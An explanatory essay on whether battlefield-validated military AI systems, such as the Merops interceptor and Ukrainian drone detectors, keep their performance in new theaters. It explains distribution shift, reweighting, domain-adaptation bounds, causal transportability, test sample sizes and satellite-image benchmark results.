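# Does battlefield-validated performance transfer when AI systems move to new theaters?

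## What changes when a military AI system moves to a new theater

A theater is a region where a war or military operation takes place, with its own terrain, population, enemy and allied systems. Armed forces often take weapons or software that did well in one theater into another, citing the results attributed to them in earlier operations (their combat record) as evidence that they will work again. Soldiers made this inference about rifles and trucks long before computers. It is harder to justify for machine learning systems, because they learn from examples that come from particular places, cameras and enemies.

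A recent case is Merops, an interceptor drone built to destroy other drones in the air. Project Eagle, a company backed by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, developed it, and it went to Ukraine in 2024. Its usual target there is the Shahed, an Iranian-designed exploding drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities and ports. By March 2026, Merops had reportedly shot down more than 1,000 drones in Ukraine (Aris, 2026, *US deploys Merops interceptor drone system to Middle East conflict*). The US Army dispatched 10,000 of the interceptors to the Middle East within five days of the start of the US-Israeli operation against Iran on February 28, 2026 (Bondarieva and Mazurenko, 2026, *US sends 10,000 Ukraine-tested interceptor drones to Middle East*). In April, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told lawmakers that the Army had bought 13,000 of them in about eight days (Inside Unmanned Systems,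 2026, *Army Deploys Ukraine-Tested Merops Interceptor at Scale to Counter Iranian Shahed Drones*).

Eight days left little room for trials in the new theater, so the Army had to rely on the system's record in Ukraine. Army Recognition's *U.S. Army deploys Ukrainian Merops anti-drone system against Iranian Shahed drones* accordingly calls the system "combat-proven". Some of that record clearly still counts in the Gulf, because Russia's Shaheds derive from Iran's and the interceptor meets an aircraft of much the same shape. But the 1,000 kills also depended partly on the crews, the radars that cue the interceptor, the climate and the jamming in Ukraine, all of which are different in the Gulf.

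### How a recognition model learns

Much of the AI in such weapons does some form of recognition. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*, AI on Ukrainian drones finds the drone's position without satellite signals by comparing the ground below with stored maps, picks out enemy equipment and people in the video, and tracks a chosen object during the final approach, even after jamming has cut the link to the operator. A human operator still makes the final decision to engage.

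A model learns to identify equipment from labeled examples. People draw a box around each object in a large set of video frames and label it as a tank, a howitzer or a soldier, for example. A training program runs the frames through the model, compares its predictions with the human labels, and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers by small amounts to bring the two closer. Nobody writes a rule for what a tank looks like, so the model uses whatever in the frames reliably appeared with the label "tank". That may be the turret and the gun barrel, but it may also be churned mud, or the tree line where crews on the front where the video was filmed tend to hide their vehicles.

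Engineers test the model on frames they held back from training. The score is a valid measure of performance on frames from the same pool, but it doesn't measure performance on frames from a new theater.

A detection rate depends on the pool of objects it is measured against, as Ukraine's own detector shows. In the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, officials say that the detector finds 70% of all enemy objects in real time and processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. *Smart weapons* words the claim more narrowly, as 70% of the enemy *equipment* that appears in the video streams of Vezha, a module of DELTA, the software Ukrainian forces use to share their picture of the battlefield. The narrower figure excludes soldiers and any equipment that no drone filmed. Under either wording, the figure describes how well the detector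 finds Russian forces in Ukrainian drone footage of Ukraine, so an army with different cameras and a different enemy cannot infer its own detection rate from it. Neither announcement gives a figure for false alarms.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

A model's distribution is the mix of scenes and objects in its input data, and how often each appears. Distribution shift is any difference between the data that engineers used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. Researchers call the setting where a system was trained or validated the "source" and the setting it moves to the "target," which here does not mean something to be attacked.

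In covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency while the correct answer for each input stays the same. Suppose a detector learned to recognize vehicles on plowed fields and in snow, and is then used in a desert. The correct label for a tank is the same there, but the detector now mostly meets scenes of which it saw few or none in training. Its errors may increase, or they may stay the same if it learned the shape of the vehicle and not the color of the ground. It is hard to tell which will happen without testing the detector in the desert.

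Prevalence shift is a change in the share of real enemy objects, or of wanted people, among the cases examined. Close to the front, most civilians have fled and nearly every truck in view is military. If the same detector is moved to a port city, there might be a thousand civilian trucks for each military one. If it mistakes one civilian truck in fifty for a military one, it raises about twenty false alarms for every real military truck. It makes no more mistakes per truck than before, but its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is far lower. Precision is what matters to a commander acting on the alarms.

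Concept shift occurs when the same appearance or behavior means something different in the new theater. A Soviet-designed tank may belong to the enemy in one theater and to an ally in the next. A man with a rifle walking along a trench line in Donetsk is almost certainly a soldier, but in a region where herders carry rifles, he may be tending livestock. More footage from the old theater does not help because its labels are wrong for the new one, so someone has to decide again what each appearance or behavior means.

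Most real moves involve all three at once, in unknown proportions.

### What differs from one theater to the next

The most obvious changes are in terrain and weather, which affect more than recognition. A drone that navigates by matching the ground to a map needs distinctive features below it, which open water and dunes may lack. A thermal camera finds a warm engine by its contrast with cooler surroundings, and the heat of a desert afternoon reduces that contrast. Ukraine's data collectors have sought variety, but only within one country's war. Brave1 Dataroom, a secure platform on which developers train and test models for intercepting drones, holds images from different weather, times of day and sensors, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

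Uniforms, civilian clothes, camouflage and the metal cages that crews weld onto vehicles also vary from war to war. The objects a detector needs to find change too. Ukraine trains its detector on frames that cover tanks, artillery, air defense systems, infantry and aerial objects. A model with only those labels cannot label a fast attack boat as one, which would be a serious omission in the Gulf.

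Sensors and viewing angle can change even within the same theater. A tank that fills the frame of a small drone's camera from a hundred meters up appears as a few dozen pixels in an image from a high-flying aircraft, and a model trained on only one of these views has no training examples of the other.

Performance also depends on the enemy. Ukrainian drones have automatic final guidance largely because Russian jamming cuts their radio links, so the design is a response to one opponent's tactics. Another opponent may jam other frequencies, use decoys, or attack in numbers the crews have never faced. The original opponent also adapts. In October 2026, Russia's defense ministry announced its own service giving drone developers combat video for training AI, with more than 40 organizations connected, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset*.

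The operators may matter more than any of this. LSE IDEAS (2026), a foreign policy think tank at the London School of Economics, cites an estimate that the pilot's skill, experience and adaptability determine up to 80% of a drone mission's success. The figure is rough, and automation should lower it. The Ukrainian defense ministry reports that one developer can automate 95% of the interception process. But if the estimate is even half right, a good part of a drone's record reflects the skill of its pilots, and buyers don't get those pilots with the drone. Intelligence Online's *Abu Dhabi s'offre l'exclusivité des intercepteurs ukrainiens de Shahed* (2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates secured exclusive rights in the Gulf to the interceptors of the Ukrainian firm SkyFall, but had a critical shortage of operators when the first deliveries arrived.

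The same deliveries suffered from incomplete integration, which points to the last item, the networks. Merops consists of a launch rail, ground-control equipment and a small interceptor, but it also links to outside sensors such as radar networks, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet. Without a radar track, the crew wouldn't know where to look, and the interceptor's own seeker would have to search the whole sky. That radar data was already available in Ukraine, but in the Gulf it has to come from air defenses that the Gulf states have tied into a US-led regional system.

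### Moving a weapon, a model or only the data

Battlefield AI can be exported in different forms. The Merops purchase moved a whole weapon, with the airframe, seeker and software together, so the model still receives images from the sensor its makers intended, but everything outside the weapon changes.

Moving a trained model means putting existing software on different hardware. The American company Shield AI is working with Ukraine to integrate its Hivemind autonomy software into Ukrainian drones, according to Odessa Journal. The camera, the flight behavior and the theater can all change at once in such a move, and any of them may cause a failure.

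When a company trains a new model on Ukrainian frames, the data do not bring a combat record with them. The new model makes its own errors, and the 70% figure applies to someone else's model. The data may also be used in a very different setting. One British pilot project combines Ukrainian data with British technology to turn buried fiber-optic cables into a sensor. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* (August 24, 2026) announces that the sensor will guard a defense site against "protestors and hostile actors trying to gain intelligence". The announcement does not specify which Ukrainian data the developers used. If the data are recordings of movement near the front, the project is a strong case of both prevalence and concept shift, because people approaching a fence in England are rarely Russian soldiers.

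### The trade in combat data and combat-proven weapons

All three kinds of transfer grew quickly in 2026, data perhaps fastest. On March 12 Ukraine's defense minister announced that allies could use the country's battlefield data to train drone software. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) explains that such data is in demand because models need it to recognize patterns, shapes and the behavior of people and machines in battle. Ukraine offered more than two million hours of drone footage, with over five terabytes arriving daily, according to Ritters (2026) in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*. Antoniuk's *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (2026) notes that Germany signed an agreement in April.

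Britain followed on August 24, gaining access to Avengers Labs, where the team behind DELTA trains recognition models. The platform holds 5 million labeled frames, most of them from DELTA. British ministers spoke of a chance to "plug and play". A defense source confirmed to Rozouvan (2026), for *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, that identifying enemy objects was among the uses under consideration. Averre (2026) reports in *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* that 12 of the 92 British companies that applied got in, and that Denmark's defense AI center gained access on November 18.

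The terms of access to Ukraine's data affect transfer. Ukraine anonymizes the data and releases them after a delay, and British firms work inside a secure perimeter from which they cannot download the frames, as Livingstone (2026) reported in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*. These precautions are sensible for a country at war, but they mean that an outside developer trains on data from a front that has since changed, and cannot freely compare the frames with images of the place where the model will be used.

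In June 2026 the private Virginia company Enabled Intelligence offered more than half a million hours of labeled drone footage from Ukraine to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries. In DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026), its chief executive, Peter Kant, said buyers get "every weather condition, every terrain type". That cannot be literally true, because Ukraine has no tropical forest and nothing like the Arabian interior. Kant did not share the sources of the footage. Before judging how closely it resembles another place, a user would want to know at least when it was filmed, on which sectors of the front and with which cameras.

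Weapons sales also rely on combat records. In March, Kullab and Arhirova (2026) reported in *The U.S. and Gulf states have made repeated requests for Ukraine's interceptor drones* that Washington and the Gulf governments kept asking for Ukrainian interceptors, which Kyiv's wartime export ban kept in the country. By late August, Ukraine had signed ten-year drone deals with Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar. The Washington Institute's *Helping the Gulf and Ukraine Build Their Counter-Drone Partnership* lists the deals and recommends Ukraine's products as "battle-tested," cheap and scalable. EDGE, the Emirati state arms group, gained its own combat record during six months of Iranian attacks on the UAE and is now expanding into Europe. Khaled Al Zaabi, an EDGE executive, calls the battle-proven stamp "the absolute selling point" in Al-Monitor's *Middle East war a boon for UAE defence giant with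 global ambitions* (2026). European buyers are thus being offered a record from the Gulf as evidence of how the systems would perform in Europe.

### The case for valuing a combat record

Buyers still have good reason to ask how a system performed in a war. UK Defence Journal observes that Ukraine's data come from conditions that are hard to reproduce in peacetime testing. Electronic warfare is the clearest example, because armies at peace must limit jamming to avoid disrupting airliners and telephones. People playing the enemy on a test range follow a plan for a limited time, whereas a real enemy looks every day for weaknesses the designers missed. In war, the users are also tired soldiers with little training, who will abandon a device that takes too long to start.

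Heavy use also exposes rare faults. Ukraine's defense ministry counted 257,264 drone hits in October 2026 alone. At that scale, a fault that occurs once in ten thousand flights will show up, though it might never appear in a trial of fifty. Many of these faults have little to do with location, including stuck launchers, software crashes, battery failures and operators misreading the screen. A system that has been through two years of war has probably had most of them fixed, and those fixes still help in a new theater.

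The choice of system also depends on the alternatives. In March 2026 the US Army was using very expensive Patriot missiles against cheap drones and needed something else within days. Merops, with 1,000 reported kills against nearly the same aircraft, was a better choice than an interceptor never used in combat, even if every difference between the theaters reduced its performance. But this comparison does not establish how many Shaheds Merops would stop over the Gulf, and a commander needs that figure to decide how many Patriots to keep in reserve.

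## What a record from one place implies about another

A commander who wants to know how many Shaheds Merops will stop over the Gulf needs its success rate there, but has data from somewhere else. Statisticians and computer scientists have worked on this problem for decades, mostly for medical trials and text classifiers. Their results depend little on the application, and the simplest require only arithmetic.

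### Reweighting a record to a new mix of conditions

An accuracy figure is an average over the conditions in which someone measured it. Suppose a detector correctly identifies 95% of vehicles in open ground and 60% in woodland. On a front where nine vehicles in ten are in the open, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. In a region where eight in ten are under trees, its overall accuracy falls to 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60% = 67%, even though its accuracy in each kind of terrain is unchanged. To predict that drop before sending the detector there, an army would need separate scores for open ground and woodland, not just the 91.5% average.

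The general method is importance weighting. Each case x in the source record receives a weight

w(x) = T(x) / S(x)

where T(x) is how often such a case occurs in the target and S(x) is how often it occurs in the source. Then

expected error in the target = average, over the source cases, of w(x) × the error on x

In the example, each open-ground case gets a weight of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and each woodland case gets a weight of 0.8/0.1, or 8. Calculating these weights requires no labels from the new theater. Reconnaissance footage showing how much of the ground is wooded and where vehicles tend to stand may be enough.

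The method is valid if there is covariate shift without concept shift, and if every kind of case that occurs in the target also occurred in the source, which is called overlap. Without overlap, S(x) is zero for some cases and the weight is undefined. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) sets out both conditions formally, calls them strong assumptions, and notes that no statistical test can verify the first. That condition can also fail unnoticed when the categories are too coarse. If "woodland" means pine plantations in one theater and palm groves in the other, the 60% may not hold in the second.

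Large weights also make the estimate less certain. If the illustrative record contains 1,000 cases, 100 of them in woodland, sampling error leaves the source accuracy uncertain by about 2 percentage points either way. The estimate for the wooded region is uncertain by about 8 points, because those 100 cases carry four-fifths of the weight.

An army often doesn't know the next theater's mix of conditions in advance. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) therefore proposes looking for the worst mix. The evaluator picks a minimum share, say 20% of the recorded cases, and finds the group of at least that size on which the model does worst. For the illustrative detector, that group is all the woodland cases plus an equal number from open ground, and accuracy on it is 77.5%. With a minimum share of 12.5%, accuracy on the worst group falls to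 67%, the same as in the region where eight in ten vehicles are under trees. A buyer can also start from the lowest acceptable accuracy. If that is 75%, the detector meets it for every group that makes up at least 17.5% of the record.

In practice, the attributes that matter (light, range, angle, vegetation) combine in too many ways to tabulate. Li and colleagues therefore train a second model to predict the error from the attributes, then average the highest predicted errors, with a correction for the second model's own mistakes. This is a useful stress test, but it only regroups cases already in the record.

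### Conditions the record does not contain

Suppose, again for illustration, that 30% of the cases in a new theater are of a kind that never occurred in the old one, and that the model is 95% accurate on the other 70%. Its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 66.5% (0.7 × 95%), if it gets every unfamiliar case wrong, to 96.5%, if it gets them all right. The record from the old theater doesn't show where in that range it will fall.

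The width of that range is the unfamiliar share, 30 points. Ten times as much footage from the old front would make the 95% more precise but would not narrow the range. Narrowing it requires either data from the new theater or an assumption. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes a family of results that assume the error is small in the part of the target where the source is uninformative. An engineer can sometimes defend this assumption. For example, a new paint scheme on a Shahed should make little difference to a radar. The assumption is harder to defend for a thermal camera looking at small boats through sea haze when every previous engagement took place over land. Experiments on satellite images from regions held out of training give some idea of how often the assumption is justified.

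Whether a case counts as "a kind never seen" depends on how narrowly the kinds are defined, and someone has to decide that. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that developers should do so when they state the performance figure, because the conditions are part of the claim. It takes automated driving as its model, where companies specify an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and traffic for which they have tested a vehicle. The US Defense Department's AI office takes a similar position. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), Kapusta, Jin and colleagues make the central claim about any system conditional on its "operating within its defined scope". A figure such as "95% on vehicles in daylight, from below 200 meters, in steppe or pine forest" is clumsy, but it lets a planner in the Gulf see how much of the local work it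 doesn't cover.

### Fewer enemies, same error rates

Prevalence shift lowers precision even when the error rates carry over perfectly, as with the trucks in the port city, and a short formula gives the size of the drop. Consider an illustrative detector that finds 90% of real enemy objects and raises a false alarm on 1% of everything else. With p standing for the share of cases that are real,

precision = 0.90 × p / (0.90 × p + 0.01 × (1 − p))

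Per 10,000 cases examined, the results are:

| Share that are real enemy objects | Real objects | Detected | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 2% | 200 | 180 | 98 | 65% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 45 | about 100 | 31% |

Operators in the first setting rightly learn to trust the alarms. If they trust them as much in the last setting, more than two of every three alarms they act on will be false. US Patriot crews in Iraq in 2003 faced this kind of shift, with many friendly aircraft in the sky and few enemy missiles.

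Even if the detector found every real object, its precision in the last row would rise only from 31% to 33%. To get back to 91%, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.045%. *The First Positive* (2022) gives a more extreme example, a test for a condition that affects one case in 250,000. If the test produces no false positives, every positive result is correct, but with one false positive per 13,000 cases, only 4.9% of positive results are correct. Cutting the test's sensitivity from 100% to 90% then lowers that figure only to 4.5%.

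A buyer should therefore ask for the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately, and compute precision using the share of enemy objects in the new theater. The result could still be wrong, because the false alarm rate may change when the harmless objects are different. A detector that rarely mistakes Ukrainian grain trucks for rocket launchers may make that mistake more often with water tankers.

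### A general bound on error in the new setting

All of these calculations need accuracy broken down by condition or by type of object. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) examines what a developer can infer from only the model's overall error in the source and unlabeled samples from both places. Its best-known result is an inequality.

target error ≤ source error + ½ d + λ

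(With finite samples there is one more term, which shrinks as the unlabeled samples grow.)

The divergence d measures how much the two places differ, based on how often models of a given type disagree with each other. Any two such models have one rate of disagreement on source data and another on target data. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these rates across all pairs of models, so it lies between 0 and 2. It requires no labels, since two models' outputs can be compared without knowing which is right.

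The last term, λ, measures how well one model could do in both places. It is the lowest combined error a developer could reach with a single model for both theaters, even if they knew the right answer to every case when choosing it.

The proof compares a model with h*, the best joint model. The model's error in the target is at most the error of h* there plus the rate at which the two disagree. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½ d higher in the target than in the source. In the source, it is at most the sum of their two error rates. Combining these three bounds gives the inequality.

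Concept shift shows why λ is needed. Suppose one vehicle in five in both theaters is the same Soviet-designed tank, which belongs to the enemy in one and to an ally in the other. The images look identical, so d can be zero. But any model that labels the tank correctly in one theater gets it wrong in the other, so λ is at least 20%. A detector with a 5% error rate in its original theater, with none of those errors on these tanks, would have an error rate of at least 20% in the new one, and no amount of unlabeled footage would reveal the problem.

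The bound is usually too loose to use, because d depends on the worst pair of models and may have nothing to do with the task. Developers estimate d by training a classifier to tell source images from target images. Snowy fields and desert are so easy to tell apart that the estimate would approach 2, making the bound on the error about 100% or higher, even though a detector that had learned the shape of a tank might still work well in the desert. Ben-David and colleagues found the bound loose in their own experiment, which used Amazon reviews of other products to train classifiers for reviews of clothing. With books or DVDs as the source, the distance alone was well above one half, which as an error rate is worse than guessing. More distant products did give higher errors, though, so an army choosing between two existing models could reasonably use d to pick the one trained on more similar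 footage, but not to forecast its error rate.

Later work has improved on this somewhat. Breitholtz and Johansson listed 25 published bounds and found that none had been fully computed in the paper that proposed it. They then computed four bounds on handwritten digits and chest X-rays, using data arranged so that overlap and covariate shift both held. All four came out above 100%. They got some useful values by using part of the training data to set the network's starting point, so that the bound had to account only for what the network learned afterwards. The tightest bound that needed no target labels was a version of importance weighting. But they assumed that the weights were known exactly, which an army could not do, and the guarantee covers average performance across many slightly different networks, not the one a developer would ship. Kapusta and colleagues write that in modern machine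 learning "there is typically no formal theory to guarantee behavior".

Tighter mathematics would not remove the problem with λ. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), similar terms appear throughout the field, and estimating them usually requires some labeled target data. An army with plenty of such data could measure its detector's error directly, without the theory. Ben-David and colleagues left λ out of their calculation for the reviews, arguing that words of praise mean the same thing whatever the product. One could argue similarly that a howitzer is a howitzer in any theater, but the argument fails for a man with a rifle, who may be a combatant in one theater and a civilian in another.

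### Causal assumptions that license a transfer

The theory of transportability deals with why a result from one setting should hold in another. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) complain that the literature on generalizing results mostly lists threats, which are differences between settings that might make a result fail, and seldom states what would have to be true for the result to hold. They call these conditions licensing assumptions, and observe that researchers avoid stating them because an explicit assumption invites criticism.

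Their main example is a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results doctors want to use in New York, where people are older on average. If the trial measured the effect of the treatment separately at each age, the obvious step is to reweight:

effect in New York = sum, over ages, of (effect at that age in Los Angeles) × (share of New Yorkers of that age)

This is the same arithmetic as for the woodland. It is correct if age itself affects how people respond and the response at each age is the same in both cities. Suppose instead that the trial recorded language skill rather than age, and that skill matters only because it is correlated with age. If the two cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers merely acquire the skill younger, reweighting by skill introduces an error where there was none. If New Yorkers are older, some adjustment may be necessary. Pearl and Bareinboim call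 transportability "a causal, not statistical notion" because the recorded data can be identical in the two cases, and only knowledge of what causes what can distinguish them.

A record that omits drone crews' experience can mispredict how crews will perform elsewhere. Suppose, with illustrative figures, that experienced crews succeed in 80% of interceptions and novices in 40%, but the record shows only whether a crew is certified. In the source theater, 90% of certified crews are experienced, so certified crews succeed 76% of the time. An ally then certifies all its crews after a short course, though only 20% of them are experienced. Reweighting the source record by certification predicts a 76% success rate for the ally, but the true rate is 48%.

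Pearl and Bareinboim's remedy is to draw the causes in a selection diagram, with an arrow from each factor to whatever it affects and a marker on every mechanism that may differ between the two places. An unmarked mechanism is explicitly assumed to work the same way in both. If every mechanism is marked, nothing transfers. Otherwise, algebraic rules show whether the result in the new place can be derived from old results plus observations that can be made there, and give the formula if it can.

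For Merops, a cautious analyst would mark the radar cue, the crew and the jamming, but perhaps not the last step, in which the interceptor strikes an aircraft of much the same shape as before. As a hypothetical example, if the seeker locked on in 80% of launches in the old theater and 90% of locks ended in a kill, the success rate there was 72%. If practice runs in the new theater produced a lock in only half the launches, and the step from lock to kill worked as before, the expected rate would be 45%. The lock rate would come from cheap local practice runs and the kill rate after lock from the old record. The estimate would be only as good as the assumption that the last step is unchanged, but critics could see that assumption and challenge it directly.

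Often the assumptions are too weak to yield a single number. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, developed a way to compute the worst result that is consistent with the data and the diagram. One of their simulated examples should worry anyone who relies on a good record from two theaters. They compared three simple classifiers in two source settings and one target:

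| What the classifier uses | Error, source 1 | Error, source 2 | Error, target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct causes of the label, plus an unstable clue | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Direct causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| An effect of the label, produced the same way everywhere | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The unstable clue was reliable in both sources but close to chance in the target. A buyer comparing records would have picked the first classifier, which was the best in both sources and failed completely in the target. The third classifier performed almost the same in the target as in the sources. Its source errors were slightly higher than the first classifier's, so a buyer looking only at the scores would have had no reason to choose it.

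### How many trials, and where

Some of the uncertainty comes simply from the limited number of trials. If a system fails 1% of the time, the chance of 300 independent trials without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. After 300 clean trials, therefore, a tester can put the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut to surgeons, which is to take 3/n as the upper limit on the risk of a complication that has not occurred in n cases.

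That limit applies to the conditions sampled. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a drug safety paper, applies the rule to each subgroup of patients separately, and the same can be done with flights. If 60 of the 300 trials took place at night, the limit for night flights is 3/60, or 5%. If none took place in a dust storm, the rule gives no limit for dust storms.

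The trials also have to be independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that a long run without failures may mean only that the environment kept supplying easy inputs, or that whoever checked the results missed the failures. The second possibility is serious in war, where crews count their own successes. As for the first, suppose 300 launches without a failure were spread over 15 nights. If each night's weather and jamming decided the outcome of every launch that night, the army has 15 independent trials, not 300, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 18%.

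Confirming a very low false alarm rate takes far more data. To show that the detector with 31% precision had reached the 0.045% false alarm rate it needed, a tester would have to run it on about 6,600 harmless local objects without a single false alarm.

Checking whether a success rate has dropped badly takes much less. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the US standards institute's handbook of statistics, gives a formula for the number of trials N that will reveal a rise in the failure rate from p₀ to p₁:

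N ≥ [ (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

The constants correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real rise in the failure rate. For a system that succeeded 90% of the time in its old theater and might manage only 70% in the new one, the failure rates p₀ and p₁ are 0.1 and 0.3, and N, the number of trials, is about 30. A correction for small samples raises N to 35. With only 30 trials and a rule of rejecting the system after seven failures, a tester would detect the drop to 70% about 84% of the time, short of the intended 90%. Smaller drops take more trials to detect, and NIST calculates that a fall from 90% to 80% requires 102.

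Armies that cannot spare 30 weapons can test fewer if they accept a higher risk of error. Telford considers a rise in the failure rate from 15% to 40% in *The Number of Tests Needed to Detect an Increase in the Proportion*, a 1992 article from the Johns Hopkins laboratory that evaluates US missiles. Firing six weapons and raising an alarm if at least two fail detects that rise 77% of the time, but gives a false alarm 22% of the time. If testers decide after each shot whether to stop or fire again, they need about five firings on average, compared with nine for a fixed test of similar quality.

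Thirty trials still give only a rough estimate. If 27 succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 74% to 98%. The trials must also represent the local mix of weather, crews and enemy tactics, which thirty launches on one clear morning would not. Repeating the same easy test makes the tester more confident in a wrong estimate. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021), written at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory for the Pentagon, explains that more samples reduce the random scatter in a test result, whereas too little variety biases the result in an unknown direction.

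The old record is still useful once local results arrive. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), from the University of Warwick, considers self-driving vehicles that move to a new area after a long period without failures. Its method gives the old evidence less weight and combines it with the new, using the most pessimistic prior beliefs consistent with what the assessor is willing to assert. In a much cruder version, 1,000 clean runs in the old area at a weight of one-tenth, plus 30 clean runs in the new one, would count as 130 and put an upper bound of about 2.3% on the failure rate. The statistics don't supply the one-tenth weight, so an assessor has to defend it with the kind of causal argument that a selection diagram makes explicit.

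Retraining a model takes more local data than checking one. In one calculation by Ben-David and colleagues, for a simple text classifier with 1,600 features, data from the original domain helped until the developer had about 3,130 labeled examples from the new one. Beyond that, it was better to discard the original data, however much there was.

An army can't tell from theory whether a system's record will carry over to a new theater, so the first few dozen local results are far more informative than another thousand from the old front. Thirty launches over the Gulf, with local crews and radars and against realistic drones, would probably be enough to detect a drop in the success rate from 90% to 70%. They would use less than a quarter of one percent of the US Army's 13,000 Merops interceptors.

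## Image recognition tested in regions it was not trained on

Theory doesn't settle how well a model handles conditions missing from its training data, but satellite images offer an inexpensive way to test this. Researchers train a model on images from some places and periods and test it on others. They know the right answer for nearly every image, which is rarely true of combat records. Most of this work concerns land use and damaged buildings, not enemy vehicles, so its figures don't apply directly to weapons. But it gives some idea of how much performance can drop in new conditions and what reduces the drop.

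### Land use on five continents

The best-known test is FMoW-WILDS, one of ten datasets that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled in *WILDS* to study distribution shift. The model assigns each satellite image to one of 62 categories of building or land use, such as shopping mall, road bridge or educational institution. The training set has 76,863 images from 2002 to 2013, taken from all five regions (Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania). One test set covers the same years but uses locations that are not in the training set. The other has 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018.

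Koh and colleagues trained a standard image network and found that its average accuracy was 59.7% on images from the training years and 53.0% on the later ones. The results by region were much less even:

| Region | Accuracy, 2002–2013 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% |

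The average score fell by less than 7 points, while the score for Africa fell by almost 37. Africa supplies few of the images, so its drop had little effect on the average. Regional scores on images from the training years would not have given any warning, because Africa's was the second highest of the five regions.

To separate the effect of time from that of place, Koh and colleagues trained another model on the same number of images, half of them from 2013 to 2018. Its average accuracy on the later test images was 57.4%, and the recent training images raised accuracy in the worst region from 32.3% to 48.6%. Koh and colleagues concluded that the large disparity between regions appears only when time and place change together. This gives an army reason to ask when footage was filmed as well as where, particularly if the supplier releases it after a delay, as Ukraine does.

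Scarce training data alone doesn't explain Africa's result, since Oceania had the fewest training images and still scored highest on the later ones. Koh and colleagues suspect that Oceania's buildings look more like those in regions with more training images, and that Africa changed more over the period. The African images also have a different mix of categories, with far fewer recreational facilities and many more single-family homes. The researchers checked whether a new satellite, WorldView-3, which entered service in 2014, had caused the decline. It apparently had not, since accuracy fell gradually from year to year rather than suddenly when the new sensor arrived.

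Koh and colleagues tried three training methods designed to make a model rely on features that hold across settings, or to improve its accuracy on the group where it does worst. Models trained with these methods all scored slightly below ordinarily trained ones on the later images, both on average and in the worst region.

FMoW-WILDS provides limited evidence about new theaters because every region appears in its training data, so it never tests a model on a continent it hasn't seen. PovertyMap, another of the benchmark's ten datasets, is a stricter test. Models must estimate household wealth from satellite images of African countries that contributed no training data. The same visual clue can indicate different levels of wealth in different countries. In Kenya and Uganda, metal roofs tend to indicate richer households than thatch, but elsewhere metal may indicate poorer ones, which would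 be a case of concept shift.

The other limitation is that Koh and colleagues included only datasets on which performance fell substantially, so the collection cannot show how often performance falls when a system is moved. They also list several shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including object recognition for self-driving cars across different locations. That task is closer to finding vehicles in drone video than classifying land use is, so the result should be counted in the evidence.

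### Better models at home are usually better abroad

A buyer choosing between two detectors may not need to know how much accuracy each will lose, as long as the better one stays better. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested whether better models stay better in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained many models on the same data. The models ranged from simple methods that look up the most similar training image to large neural networks. They scored each model on a test set from the source and another from the target, then plotted the two scores against each other.

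On FMoW-WILDS, the source and target scores of 162 models fell almost exactly on a line when plotted against each other. (The scale was stretched near 0% and 100%, where equal steps in accuracy are harder to achieve.) The fit, R², was 0.984, where 1 would mean the source score predicted the target score perfectly. Training a model for longer, or on more images from the source, moved it up the line but not off it. The line ran below the one where the two scores are equal, so even the best models lost accuracy on the later images.

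If results in a new theater follow this pattern, combat records are useful for ranking systems but misleading as forecasts of how well they will perform there. An army that has tested a few detectors in both places could fit the line to their scores and use it to estimate another detector's score in the new theater from its result at home alone.

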